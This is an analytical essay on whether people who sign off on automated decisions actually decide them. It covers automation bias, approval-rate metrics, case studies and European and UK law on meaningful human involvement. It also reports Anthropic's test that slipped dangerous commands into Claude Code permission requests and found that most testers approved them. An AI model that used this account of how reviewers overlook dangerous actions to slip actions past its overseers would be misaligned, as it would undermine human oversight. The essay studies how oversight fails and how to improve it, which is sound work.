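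Hierarchy is a harder problem for both theories. Bratman sets aside the complications of larger groups. On Gilbert's theory, people can commit in advance, within limits, to whatever one member decides, which fits an office with a head. But Ruth could then be a party to a standard nobody had asked her about, merely because she had agreed to go along with the head's decisions. That is uncomfortably close to the promise to obey that Rousseau thought dissolves a people. It seems better to say that such an agreement gives Ruth a duty to apply the standard, but she takes part in deciding it only if she can also contest it.

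### Who is on the other side?

Ruth may have nobody to share a decision with, since a program drafted the award and, on most views, a program has no will. On Gilbert's account, Marta can rebuke José for stopping, but it would be pointless for Ruth to rebuke the software.

The other parties may be the people who set the system's aims. This fits a program like Avola, whose rules somebody derived from the written law. It fits less well if contractors coded the rules three years ago and left, and nobody has maintained them since. Ruth can then read the rules, but nobody will respond to her objections, so she has no partner in Bratman's sense or in Gilbert's.

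The reply is weakest for systems that learn from past cases. Walton (2026), in *The Decision No One Authored*, describes a firm that trains a system on its old hiring records to predict who will be a "high performer". A recruiter can overrule any ranking, but the idea of merit behind the rankings comes from data she never examined, and perhaps nobody ever chose it. The paper is an unrefereed preprint, and Walton discloses that he used AI models for some of the drafting, so it carries little authority, but the example is a good one. He also points out that the firm lacks an act of judgement, and would still lack it if the machine turned out to have a mind.

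An office can supply that act by making someone responsible for the standard, including any standard a system has picked up from old files, and requiring that person to answer caseworkers who question it. The objection also doesn't apply to every decision. Someone who works out her own budget with a calculator still makes the decision, though she shares it with nobody. But a caseworker rarely has the authority to settle by herself what counts as proof of rent, so to take part in that decision she needs someone to settle it with.

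### Being asked why

Walton takes the term *answerability* from the philosopher David Shoemaker. It means the standing to be asked for one's reasons, and it comes closest to explaining the difference between Nadia and Ruth.

Suppose the woman in the spare room calls to ask why she has been given nothing for rent. Martin can say only that the draft had nothing in it, which explains his approval but not the award. Nadia can give a relevant fact that she found herself, which is that there is no tenancy agreement on file. But if the woman asks why she needs one when the bank can confirm her payments, Nadia has to refer her to the policy team or repeat the team's reasons without offering them as her own. Ruth can also explain what the requirement is for, whether she thinks it is right, and what she has done about it.

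Ruth can't answer every question either. If the woman asks why the law helps only people with savings below a certain sum, Ruth has to refer her to parliament. So a person is a party to a decision only with respect to a particular question. Nadia is a full party to deciding whether a draft meets the standard, and it would be unfair to call her a rubber stamp. Ruth is also a party to deciding what the standard should be, but neither is a party to deciding what the law should be.

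Ruth differs from Nadia in her view of the benefit and in her powers, and a caseworker could have either without the other. A caseworker with Ruth's view but only Nadia's powers would see that the woman can't pay her rent, but could only sign the draft or refuse it without effect. She could be asked why she signed, but not why the standard is as it is. A caseworker with Ruth's powers who never thinks about what the benefit is for has a part in the decision but neglects it. She could be asked why she let a bad standard stand, and would have no answer. *Beyond Procedural Compliance* (Xie and Cullen, 2025) makes a similar point about training, that knowing how an AI system works helps people to operate within it but does not by itself enable them to question or redirect it.

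Ruth can remain a party to the decision without challenging the standard every morning. Rousseau thought that a people confirms the old laws it could repeal but doesn't. By the same reasoning, though he didn't apply it to officials, Ruth adopts the standard each time she approves an ordinary award under it, provided she has thought about the standard and knows she could contest it.

Perhaps the office could make Nadia a party to the decision without giving her any new right, by changing how she reads the standard. Crafa and Scantamburlo (2025), in *Exploring Moral Exercises for Human Oversight of AI systems*, complain that organisations bring in human oversight to allow discretion and then define it as a fixed procedure, much like the algorithms it is meant to supervise. They draw on the historian Lorraine Daston's distinction between rules that people execute exactly and rules that serve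 as models, which people adapt to each case. Someone who follows a model has to recognise exceptions. If Nadia treated the written agreement as a model of good proof, she could accept the bank statements on her own authority.

This would help the woman in the spare room sooner than a request to the policy team would. But another caseworker might adapt the same model differently and refuse someone in the same position, which is what Nadia was trying to prevent. When Ruth gets the standard changed, the change applies to everybody. An office could reasonably allow discretion in urgent cases and require the caseworker to report each exception, so that the policy team can decide whether to make it part of the standard.

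### How independent must she be?

Ruth might have a view of what the benefit is for that she absorbed from the software. Baum and Laux describe a doctor who oversees an early-warning system in intensive care. The system issues alerts without her and she can overrule them, but after long use, her sense of which patients are in danger comes partly from its predictions, even when she disagrees with it. After five years of drafts, Ruth might similarly think of a proper tenant as someone with a tenancy agreement, and never notice the bank statements.

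Sterz and colleagues mention two ways to protect a reviewer's own judgement. The office could hide the draft until she has made up her mind, or make her think about the case for a while before she decides. The second seems to reduce the influence of the system's answer somewhat, though people like such systems less.

A reviewer who serves as a check needs more independence than one who is a party to the decision. If Nadia's idea of a correct award came from the system's drafts, she would share its mistakes and catch none of them. But people who decide something together are expected to influence one another, so Ruth may change her mind because of a draft and still be a party, as long as she can say what in the draft persuaded her.

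Taking part can also make someone a worse check. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a manager who must invite only the best candidates to interview and also guard against unfairness in the shortlist. Her duties conflict if the only remedy for unfairness is to invite people who look less suitable. Ruth has a milder version of this problem once the policy team adopts her proposal, because she will be slow to see what is wrong with a rule she asked for. Baum and Laux suggest that when one person has to both act within a process and oversee it, somebody independent should review the results at a higher level. So the office shouldn't try to make Nadia a participant like Ruth, because it needs both someone who helps set the standard and someone who had no part in setting it.

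### Procedures that need no further aim

All this assumes that an award can be right or wrong regardless of how the office reached it. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the philosopher John Rawls distinguished three kinds of procedure by whether there is an independent standard for a fair outcome and whether the procedure can be relied on to meet it. In *perfect procedural justice*, both are true. For example, if equal slices of a cake are fair, people can get them by letting one person cut and take the last slice. A criminal trial is *imperfect*, because it should convict only the guilty but no set of rules guarantees that it will. In *pure* procedural justice, there is no independent standard, and any outcome of a fair procedure is fair, as with the winnings from a series of fair bets.

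A benefits award is like a trial, but Martin treats it like a fair bet. That would be fine for some choices. When two applicants have claims on the last hardship grant and neither claim is stronger, the office could draw lots, and whoever ran the draw would need no view about who ought to win. But somebody would first have to judge that neither claim was stronger.

Rawls added that the result of a pure procedure is fair only if people actually carry the procedure out. Nobody can justify giving the grant to one applicant by saying that she could have won the draw. Rousseau likewise thought that the citizens in his assembly had to hold the vote, even though he also thought that the outvoted were mistaken, which implies that the question had a right answer. If a caseworker's part in an award had this sort of value, no system could replace it, however well it predicted her decisions.

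The case for valuing participation for its own sake is weak in a benefits office. Citizens have a claim to make the laws they live under, but Ruth has no comparable claim to decide a stranger's income. Her participation has to be justified mainly by improving awards and standards, or by giving applicants someone who can answer them.

### If the system is more accurate

Ruth's participation may fail that test, because she could make the awards worse. Sterz and colleagues report the irony that developers build many AI systems to outperform human experts, and organisations then appoint those same experts to oversee them.

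Suppose the system gets 30 drafts in 1,000 wrong. Ruth corrects 20 of them, which is a good record. But she also changes 30 of the 970 drafts that were right. The office now pays 40 wrong awards, ten more than if she had stayed at home. In general, if *e* is the share of drafts that are wrong, *c* the share of wrong drafts that she puts right, and *f* the share of right drafts that she spoils, her review reduces errors only when

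*c* × *e* > *f* × (1 − *e*).

As the system improves, it becomes harder for any reviewer to help. If 30 drafts are wrong and the reviewer corrects 20 of them, she must spoil fewer than 20 good ones to help overall. If only three drafts in 1,000 are wrong and she still corrects two-thirds of them, she can spoil only one of the other 997.

One response is to let the reviewer decide only when the system is unsure. Sterz and colleagues describe a method in which a system proposes a set of answers that contains the correct one with at least a chosen probability. If the set has one answer, the system acts on it. If it has several, a person chooses among them. For certain tasks, this makes the joint decisions more accurate.

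But accuracy depends on the standard used to measure it. The draft for the woman in the spare room counts as one of the 970 correct ones because, under this standard, rent doesn't count without a written agreement. A system built to apply that standard would propose nothing for housing as its only answer, with complete confidence. Ruth's intervention would count as one of the errors she introduced.

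So the office can partly separate catching errors from judging aims. It could leave the arithmetic to the system and Nadia, and forbid Ruth to change a figure just because it looks wrong to her. She would keep the right to challenge the standard, and the policy team would decide whether to change it. Ruth's mistakes about figures would then no longer affect accuracy by the current standard. *Don't blame me* (2026) supports fitting the reviewer's role to its purpose in this way. It suggests that knowledge of the situation and influence over the outcome may matter less when oversight serves only to improve performance, but that a person whose job is to prevent ethically bad outcomes needs both.

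The separation can't be complete, because Ruth discovered the fault in the standard by reading one woman's bank statements. If she saw only monthly totals, she would see a steady number of awards with nothing for housing and no sign of a problem. She has to keep reading some files closely, including some that the system rates as high-confidence. The office could give her fifty a month, chosen at random and without the drafts. It would lose little accuracy, but an applicant whose file wasn't chosen would have to wait until Ruth found the same problem in someone else's.

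## Do people who sign off on automated decisions in fact decide them?

A benefits office can easily find out how often its caseworkers approve drafts, because the log records every click, but it may not know how many of those drafts were wrong. The Dutch municipality that uses Avola kept no count of wrong drafts, and without that count, little can be inferred about caseworkers from how often they approve.

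### What an approval rate can show

Suppose Ruth and Martin each receive 10,000 draft awards a year, and 200 of each 10,000 are wrong. Martin's manager has warned him that approving everything looks careless, so he now rejects every fiftieth draft without opening it. About four of the 200 drafts he rejects will be wrong, by chance. Ruth also rejects 200 drafts, so she has the same override rate of 2 per cent, but 160 of the drafts she rejects are wrong.

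A better measure takes the share of wrong awards that a caseworker rejects and subtracts the share of right awards that she rejects.

| | Drafts rejected | Wrong awards rejected | Right awards rejected | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Martin | 200 of 10,000 (2%) | 4 of 200 (2%) | 196 of 9,800 (2%) | 0 points |
| Ruth | 200 of 10,000 (2%) | 160 of 200 (80%) | 40 of 9,800 (0.4%) | about 80 points |

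Medical statisticians judge diagnostic tests by Youden's index. Applied to reviewers, the index is the share of faulty drafts they reject minus the share of sound drafts they reject. Reviewers whose rejections are unrelated to the errors score about zero, whether they reject no drafts, all of them or every fiftieth.

An approval rate may be high because the drafts are good. If only 20 of the 10,000 awards were wrong, and Ruth rejected 16 of those and four correct ones, she would approve 99.8 per cent of the drafts and still score about 80 points.

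The approval rate limits how many errors reviewers can have caught, if the system's error rate is known. If a tenth of the drafts are wrong and caseworkers reject one draft in a hundred, they have caught at most a tenth of the errors. Reviewing time also limits how much checking they can have done, because someone who spends one second on a file hasn't read it, however good the drafts are. But calculating the last column of the table requires knowing which drafts were wrong, and that usually takes an experiment.

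### From cockpits to courtrooms

Psychologists use the term *automation bias* for the tendency to follow an automated recommendation without enough checking. A caseworker makes an error of commission when she approves a draft with the wrong rent, and an error of omission when she doesn't look for a problem because the system failed to flag it. Early evidence came from flight simulator studies. According to the World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox*, an opinion article from July 2026, those studies found error rates of around 55 per cent in some scenarios, even though the pilots had the information they needed in front of them.

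Governments have included human review in their rules for algorithms. Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, collected 41 such policy documents, more than half of them laws or bills. Twenty restrict decisions made by a machine alone, fourteen stress the discretion of the official who uses it, and seven ask for human involvement to be "meaningful". Green compared the policies with research on how people respond to an algorithm's advice, and concluded that most of this research counts against the policies' shared assumption that a person can reliably notice and correct the algorithm's mistakes.

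In two 2019 papers, Green and Chen studied people who made predictions with the help of an algorithm's risk scores. Such advice can make people's predictions more accurate, but people struggled to judge how accurate the scores were, and they usually chose badly when and how to depart from them. They also used the advice in racially biased ways. Martin scores zero because he isn't trying, but these results suggest that people who try may not score much better.

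Outside the laboratory, officials both follow and overrule algorithms too readily. Green reports that police in London judged a live facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges regularly depart from risk scores, often to detain defendants whom the tool recommended releasing. They also often treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score.

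These judges act on their own views instead of automatically approving recommendations, so the decisions are theirs, including the unfair ones.

Green's other objection is that oversight policies make faulty algorithms look acceptable. Because a person will check each result, an agency can adopt a tool without having to defend it, and can blame that person when something goes wrong. Research on public attitudes gives him some support. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI*, an overview for general readers, finds strong evidence that people are more willing to accept an AI system when a human is involved, but much less evidence that the human makes it safer. Green would require an agency to publish evidence that its form of oversight works, and to win public approval, before using the algorithm.

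### Two experiments from 2026

More recent experiments show that automation bias can be fairly rare. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared West Point cadets with members of the American public, all advised by an AI system. The public followed incorrect advice in 9.0 per cent of cases (143 times) and the cadets in 3.9 per cent (20 times). A gap this large is very unlikely to be due to chance, but the comparison can't show whether military education caused it, because cadets differ from the public in many other ways. The experiment also measured only errors of commission, in which people follow bad advice, so the cadets might be no better than the public at noticing what the system has missed.

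In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples, then saw an AI system's estimates and could revise their own. A judgement counted as correct if it placed the sample on the right side of a 25 per cent threshold. In 560 assessments with AI support, experts moved their estimate across the threshold to agree with the AI 67 times. They corrected a mistake of their own in 29 of these cases and gave up a correct judgement in 38.

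The study reports an automation bias rate of about 7 per cent (38 of 560 assessments). But in some of those assessments the AI was right or the expert was already wrong, so the expert could not have given up a correct judgement for bad advice. The rate must have been higher among the rest. The numbers are also small, and the study gives only descriptive statistics for this result.

### Seconds per case

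Some of the most exact figures on how long people spend reviewing automated decisions come from American health insurance. Many states expect a doctor employed by the insurer to review a claim before rejecting it on medical grounds. The insurer Cigna uses a system called PxDx, which checks the code for a test or treatment against the diagnoses for which the company accepts it. ProPublica reported, based on internal records, that Cigna's doctors used this method to deny more than 300,000 payment requests in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A former Cigna doctor said that signing fifty denials took ten seconds.

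Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that its doctors could reject claims without examining them. Cigna (2023) later described PxDx as simple code-matching software, not artificial intelligence, and said that no patient is denied care because it applies only after treatment. The timing limits the harm, although patients may still have to pay the bill. But a doctor can't examine much in 1.2 seconds, whatever kind of software produced the denial.

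The former employees say Cigna's doctors saw no patient records. If so, a doctor who distrusted the software would have had nothing to check it against, and automation bias isn't the best explanation of what happened. Cigna's sign-off would then be a clearer case than Martin's of a procedure without its own aim, since Martin could at least open the file.

From 2014, public employment offices in Poland used a system that sorted unemployed people into three groups, based on 24 pieces of information about each person. The group determined what help they could apply for. The clerk could accept or refuse the result, but according to AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, early statistics indicated that clerks overrode just under one result in a hundred. Most lacked the time to consider cases in detail, and they also feared trouble with supervisors if somebody later questioned a decision.

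Nobody published an error rate for the Polish system, so the override figure can't show how many mistakes the clerks missed. But the low number of overrides clearly didn't reflect confidence in the system. In a government evaluation, 44 per cent of local job centres said the profiling was useless in their daily work, and 80 per cent said the system should change. Rousseau warned that fear can turn votes into acclamation, and these approvals seem to have had a similar cause. In many offices, the computer in effect made the decision, while in others its result was only one part of a broader assessment. The government decided to abolish the system by the end of 2019.

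Israeli intelligence officers described a system called Lavender, used in the war in Gaza, which scored almost everyone in the territory from 1 to 100 and reportedly produced a list of as many as 37,000 potential targets. According to Fortune (2024), which could not verify the accounts, the officers said that Lavender was known to be only 90 per cent accurate and that they spent seconds on each name, mostly confirming that the target was a man. +972 Magazine's *Why human agency is still central to Israel's AI-powered warfare* puts the time at 20 seconds. If 90 per cent of 37,000 names were correct, about 3,700 were wrong. Checking that the target was a man could have caught only the cases where the system had wrongly picked a woman.

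The Israeli army replied that its analysts "must conduct independent examinations" to verify that each target meets the definitions in international law, The Conversation reported. The army was stating a requirement and the officers were describing what they did, so both could be accurate. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* suggests that if the checks were as hurried as the officers say, the likely reasons were automation bias, pressure to approve large numbers of targets, and tiredness.

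### Approving an AI agent's commands

None of these workplaces published the figures needed to tell a careful reviewer from a careless one. Software development has figures that come closer. Claude Code, a program made by the AI company Anthropic, writes software and runs commands on a user's computer. In its manual mode, it asks for permission before it acts. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users approve 97 per cent of these requests and suggests that many users click by reflex. The approval rate alone can't establish that, because most of the commands are probably safe.

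But Anthropic also planted errors. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers, who knew they were being evaluated but not what for. During each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced one permission request, and only 143 testers (13.6 per cent) refused it. If they refused ordinary commands about 3 per cent of the time, as users in general do, they would score about 11 points on the measure on which Ruth scored 80. The share of dangerous commands they blocked also fell during a session, from about 17 per cent early on to about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests.

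Anthropic has a commercial interest in these results. It published them to explain why an automated check would now replace most of the requests, and it reports that this check blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. The testers also had none of their own work to lose, so developers on real projects might take more care. The company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes.

Users reject 39 per cent of the plans Claude presents before starting work, against 3 per cent of its individual requests. Plans may need changing more often than commands, so this doesn't prove that people read them more closely. But someone reading a plan is deciding whether it is what she wants done, which she knows better than the software does. Judging a command takes technical knowledge, and her answer will nearly always be the same.

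Many users stop signing off on each step as they gain experience. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* describes an earlier Anthropic study, in which experienced users let the program run without approving each step but interrupted it more often. An interruption is probably better evidence of judgement than an approval, because the user could have carried on working without interrupting. Silence between interruptions is harder to interpret, since the user may be satisfied or may not be looking.

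### Where review worked

Human reviewers have caught errors outside the laboratory. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff choose which reports of child abuse and neglect to investigate with the help of a tool that predicts how likely a child is to be removed from home within two years. Green cites an evaluation that found staff were able to override many of the tool's errors. Supervisors have full discretion over these decisions, and the staff who screen reports can consider the allegation as well as the tool's score.

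A Cigna denial was also reversed after a closer review. Nick van Terheyden, a doctor in Maryland, had a blood test that confirmed a vitamin D deficiency, and Cigna refused to pay the 350 dollars it cost. When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier deficiency, although he could hardly have documented one without a test. An outside doctor then reviewed the medical record and found the test justified, and Cigna paid. This took seven months. Cigna had estimated that only 5 per cent of people would appeal after a PxDx denial, so most denied claims would never reach such a reviewer.

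Both the Allegheny staff and the outside doctor had information besides the system's output to judge by. That doesn't guarantee a good review, since the second Cigna doctor had van Terheyden's records too. But a reviewer who has only the output can do little more than check whether it looks odd.

### Why errors get through

People approve cases without reading them partly because there are so many. Cigna sent its medical directors a monthly scorecard of the cases they had cleared, much as Martin's manager counts his files. The decline among Anthropic's testers suggests that attention also falls when nobody is counting how many requests they handle. But part of that decline may arise because testers who click without reading get through more requests, so they are overrepresented among those who have seen fifty.

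Time pressure may harm decisions in a different way from high volume. In the pathology experiment, the rate of automation bias stayed at about 7 per cent under time pressure, but the resulting estimates were further from the truth. If the same held in a benefits office, giving Martin twice as long per file might make his mistakes smaller but no less frequent.

Even a reviewer with plenty of time can *anchor* on the draft, meaning that her own estimate stays too close to the number she has seen. If Ruth would have awarded 500 pounds but the draft figure is 440, she may settle on 470 and believe that she has corrected it. Counts of errors can miss this, because a pathologist who lowers her estimate from 50 per cent to 35 after seeing an AI estimate of 20 has moved halfway towards it but is still above the 25 per cent threshold.

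Of these causes, the burden of refusing has the best experimental support. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people did an annotation task with suggestions labelled as AI-generated. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort. People with a more favourable view of AI also corrected fewer. That effort was presumably slight compared with what the Polish clerks had to fear from their supervisors.

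Loss of skill works more slowly. *The oversight paradox* argues that people stay able to check a system by doing the work themselves, which the system now does for them. A lawyer who spends two years reviewing contracts drafted by AI may get worse at noticing when somebody has left out a clause on purpose. The article gives examples like this but no measurements of reviewers before and after they began using AI. The idea is plausible, and Green cites a similar 1983 argument about industrial automation, but the evidence for it here is weaker than for the effect of effort. It would matter a good deal if true, because an office can't restore a caseworker's lost skill as quickly as it can shorten a form.

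### What helps

One remedy is to make people decide before they see the system's answer. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), which tests language models rather than people, summarises research in which this reduced over-reliance. It doesn't remove the problem, since the pathologists gave their own estimates first and still abandoned 38 correct judgements. Deciding first also uses up most of the time that automation was supposed to save, unless the office limits it to a sample, such as the fifty files a month that Ruth might read without the drafts. Reading those files would also give her some of the practice that *The oversight paradox* recommends, which the article compares to the rule that pilots must regularly fly without the autopilot.

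*Trusting the Tool* summarises research which found that explanations can make people rely on an AI system even more. But they reduce over-reliance when checking the answer is easy compared with solving the problem from scratch. A fluent paragraph about why an award is right might therefore make a caseworker rely on the system more, whereas a link to the page of the tenancy agreement that shows the rent would let them check the figure in a few seconds.

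The annotation experiment suggests that correcting a draft should take no more effort than approving it. An office could shorten the rejection form, or it could require a reason for approvals as well as rejections. The experiment didn't test the second change, and Martin could get around it by pasting "checked against file" under every approval. Cheating would be harder if the screen left the rent blank and he had to enter it from the latest tenancy agreement.

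An office could make all of these changes and still not know whether its reviewers had improved. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard way for banks to describe what their AI agents may do and who approves it. Under the draft, a bank's claim about how much its agent does without a person fails if the approval logs show "reflexive acceptance". Approvals every 1.2 seconds could be evidence of this. An approval rate of 97 per cent wouldn't be enough, so a bank would also need to plant errors, as Anthropic did, along with harmless cases that look suspicious. Without the harmless cases, a reviewer could do well by rejecting everything.

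### Catching errors and having an aim

In all these experiments, the researchers knew the right answer in advance. Such studies can measure how well a reviewer applies a standard, but not whether she cares about its purpose. Nadia would get an excellent score, while Ruth would lose points for questioning the award to the woman in the spare room.

A low score is only weak evidence that a reviewer has stopped deciding. Some of the pathologists who gave up a correct estimate may have thought hard about the sample and found the AI's figure more convincing. If so, they were wrong, but they still made a judgement about the patient's tissue. The evidence is stronger when the reviewer also spent almost no time on the case or never had access to the file.

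*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* reports on workshops in which four groups of three people with a background in psychology or computer science checked an AI system's grading of student tests. They had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or about 15 seconds for each. Participants often checked every test, and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred tasks such as making sure that borderline cases received a fair grade, and said that they wanted to contribute something meaningful. The workshops can't show how common such wishes are, but they suggest that some reviewers have aims that a count of missed errors doesn't measure.

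Researchers could test for an aim more directly by planting drafts that follow the written standard perfectly but defeat the purpose of the benefit, as the award to the woman in the spare room does, and recording which caseworkers object. They could also tell half the caseworkers that the benefit exists to keep people in their present homes, and the other half that it exists to help them move somewhere cheaper, while leaving the standard as it is. If both groups objected to the same drafts, the purpose probably played no part in their decisions. If their objections differed with the purpose they were given, they were at least judging awards by that purpose, though the researchers would still have to ask them whether they had made it their own or were only following instructions.

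## How do laws tell meaningful involvement from a token signature?

A judge or regulator reviewing a disputed award usually can't run an experiment on the caseworker who approved it. She must work out from the log, a job description and perhaps the caseworker's own account whether a person took part in the decision. The answer matters in European and British data protection law because some of the strongest protections apply only to decisions in which no human was meaningfully involved.

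### The token gesture

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A benefits award clearly has such effects. The right does not cover decisions that a contract requires, a law authorises or the person has explicitly agreed to. But the word "solely" suggests that an organisation could easily avoid the rule by having someone click a button at the end.

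European regulators' guidance rules out token human review. The ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, quotes it as requiring a reviewer who has "the appropriate authority and capability to change the decision" and who assesses all the relevant data. That passage concerns reviews that people request after an automated decision, but the ICO thinks similar conditions apply to someone who reviews a draft beforehand. In the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about automated decision-making and profiling?*, written before Britain changed its law, the test is whether a person reviews the decision before it takes effect and has discretion to alter it, or is "simply applying the decision taken by the automated system". Martin has discretion but doesn't review the draft, so by that test he is simply applying it.

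According to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision-making* (2019), the ICO also advised that reviewers should not routinely apply a system's recommendation, and should not have to fear a penalty for overruling it. Routine approval is hard to establish from a log, because Ruth also approves nearly every draft. It is easier to check for penalties, because a regulator who knows nothing about Martin can still read his office's rule that he must justify every rejection in writing.

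A person at the end of the process may also be involved too late to have a meaningful part in the decision. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gives lenders a score for how likely someone is to repay. A woman who had been refused a loan asked how SCHUFA had calculated her score, and the agency replied that lenders, not SCHUFA, made the decisions. In December 2023 the EU Court of Justice held in case C-634/21 that producing a score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The court reasoned that there would otherwise be a gap in legal protection, because the agency could say it had decided nothing and the lender could not explain the score.

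Suppose the benefits office bought a fraud score from a contractor, and its caseworkers stopped payments to almost everyone who scored above 80. Under the court's reasoning, the contractor's scoring could count as the decision, even though caseworkers stopped the payments. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), by the EDPS, which supervises data protection in the EU's own institutions, similarly recommends that organisations presume a system is deciding by itself if staff rely heavily on its recommendations. It does not offer this as an interpretation of the law.

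### What courts have accepted

In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on a claim by drivers whose accounts Uber had closed on suspicion of fraud. Uber said its risk team had reviewed the software's findings, and a lower court had accepted this two years earlier. But the appeal court held that Uber had failed to show that its staff's part in the decisions was much more than purely symbolic. Article 22 of the GDPR therefore applied, and the drivers were entitled to information about how Uber had decided to close their accounts.

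Uber had to show what its reviewers did, which matters for other organisations too. If the family who received too little for rent brought a similar claim, the benefits office would need better evidence than a log entry reading "approved". Martin's training certificate would show only that he was able to review the file.

The Wisconsin Supreme Court was easier to satisfy than the Amsterdam judges, who wanted evidence of a real review. In *State v Loomis*, which Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) discuss in *Unequal Uncertainty*, it allowed judges to use COMPAS, a program that predicts reoffending, and mostly relied on them to carry out a real review. The score could not be the sole basis for a sentence, judges had to exercise their own judgment, and every report had to carry five written warnings about the program's limits. Sargeant and colleagues doubt that the warnings achieve much,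 because judges have little means of evaluating the program and seeing the score will still pull their own estimate towards it.

### Britain's new test

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 with provisions that came fully into force on 5 February 2026. A decision is now solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". The new law generally permits such decisions, which the old one prohibited with exceptions, and its restrictions apply mainly to sensitive data. Organisations must tell people about the decision and let them respond to it, contest it and ask for a human to intervene.

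Parliament did not define "meaningful". It required only that anyone applying the test consider, among other things, how far a decision rests on profiling, which means evaluating people by automated analysis of their data. It also let ministers make regulations, with Parliament's approval, declaring that certain kinds of case do or do not have meaningful human involvement. A minister could therefore propose that a click like Martin's counts as meaningful involvement.

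The ICO has tried to give the word some content. In the draft guidance ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), a reviewer should

- assess the decision at a point when this can still affect the outcome,
- be able to influence the outcome,
- have the discretion and authority to alter the decision,
- have the training to understand the system's logic, limits and risks, and
- take into account the data and factors behind the decision.

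She should do this for every decision, since spot checks leave the unchecked decisions with no human involvement. The organisation should also record how she was involved.

Martin meets the middle three conditions but fails the first and last, because he assesses nothing and never opens the file. Nadia, who checks every draft against the office's standard, meets all five. If Ruth's screen only lets her approve or reject, it isn't obvious that she has authority to "alter" an award. When the draft is for 110 pounds and a refusal leaves the applicant with 100, she can change the outcome, but not to the 500 pounds she thinks is right. The final guidance could settle this by specifying whether the power to reject is enough.

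Oddly, applying the test properly means that an applicant whose file goes to Martin has received an automated decision and is entitled to the Act's safeguards, while one whose file goes to Ruth is not. Neither applicant knows which caseworker she got, and the office may not know that the two caseworkers work differently.

The guidance was still a draft in August 2026, according to Arnold & Porter's *The ICO's New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice* (2026). The ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) describes the guidance as groundwork for a statutory code. Courts will have to take that code into account in relevant cases, which they need not do with ordinary guidance.

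### A reason to add a person

LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), a guide to human review in the UK, explains that review is a legal duty for organisations and also determines whether the rules on solely automated decisions apply to them. The second effect creates a bad incentive. Sargeant and colleagues point out that a firm may be able to avoid the Act's safeguards by putting a person into the process, even if her review is perfunctory. Wilson and colleagues describe the same problem in the EU's proposed AI Liability Directive, since withdrawn. It excluded some systems in which a human played a role, which gave companies a reason to claim human involvement.

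Official figures on automated decisions are hard to interpret for the same reason. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026) reports that only 1 per cent of British businesses handling digital personal data, and 10 per cent of large ones, said they made automated decisions in 2024. Many organisations call their systems "decision support" instead. The ICO infers that fully automated decisions are rare because people remain involved in so many systems. That inference seems too quick, because the figures reflect what organisations call their systems, and Martin's office would also call its program decision support. Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment* reports that when the ICO looked at recruitment, it concluded that more safeguards needed to apply than employers seemed to have in place.

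The draft guidance may also leave out some benefits systems. In the ICO's view, a system that merely applies a simple rule set by a person does not make a decision, as when a shop's till rejects payment cards the shop has chosen not to accept. The ICO's older guidance listed any social security process that works out entitlement automatically as an example of an automated decision, but the new draft adds the words "based on profiling". A program like Avola, which applies coded rules drawn from welfare law, might therefore fall outside the test, because the people who set the rules made the decision. Yet under the same draft, designing a system does not count as meaningful involvement, since designers work long before any particular case arises. An office would need to know how to distinguish setting a rule from designing a system.

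The Act sets a much lower standard for the intelligence services. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if the process includes no opportunity for a human being "to accept, reject or influence the decision". Martin would easily meet this standard, and so would the soldier who presses a fire button whenever a light comes on, provided he is free not to press it.

### Oversight under the AI Act

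The EU's AI Act regulates the system whether or not a person makes the final decision. Under Article 14, developers must design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. Organisations that use these systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. For most uses of remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

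The Act's high-risk list includes systems that public authorities use to assess eligibility for benefits, but the duties for these systems do not apply yet. "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (National Law Review, July 2026) gives the postponed dates as 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as benefits and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The Act's recitals exclude programs that only execute rules written entirely by people, so an office that runs hand-coded rules may never have to comply with Article 14.

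Verfassungsblog's *A Warm Body in the Loop* (2025), by the legal scholars Sebastian Schwemer and Ida Koivisto, criticises Article 14 for presuming almost superhuman abilities in people who may not understand the system they are monitoring. Martin presents the opposite difficulty, because Article 14 mostly lists what an overseer must be able to do, and he can do all of it.

### Does any test ask about aims?

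The table compares what each test requires of the reviewer.

| | Authority | Competence | Information | Time | Aims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU guidance on Article 22 | Can change the decision | Capable of changing it | Assesses all relevant data | No minimum | Not mentioned |
| ICO draft, 2026 | Can alter the decision | Trained and qualified | Considers the data behind the decision | Must act before the decision applies | Not mentioned |
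| UK intelligence services | Can accept, reject or influence | None required | None required | None required | Not mentioned |
| EU AI Act | Can override or stop the system | Competent and trained | Can interpret the output | No minimum | Not mentioned |
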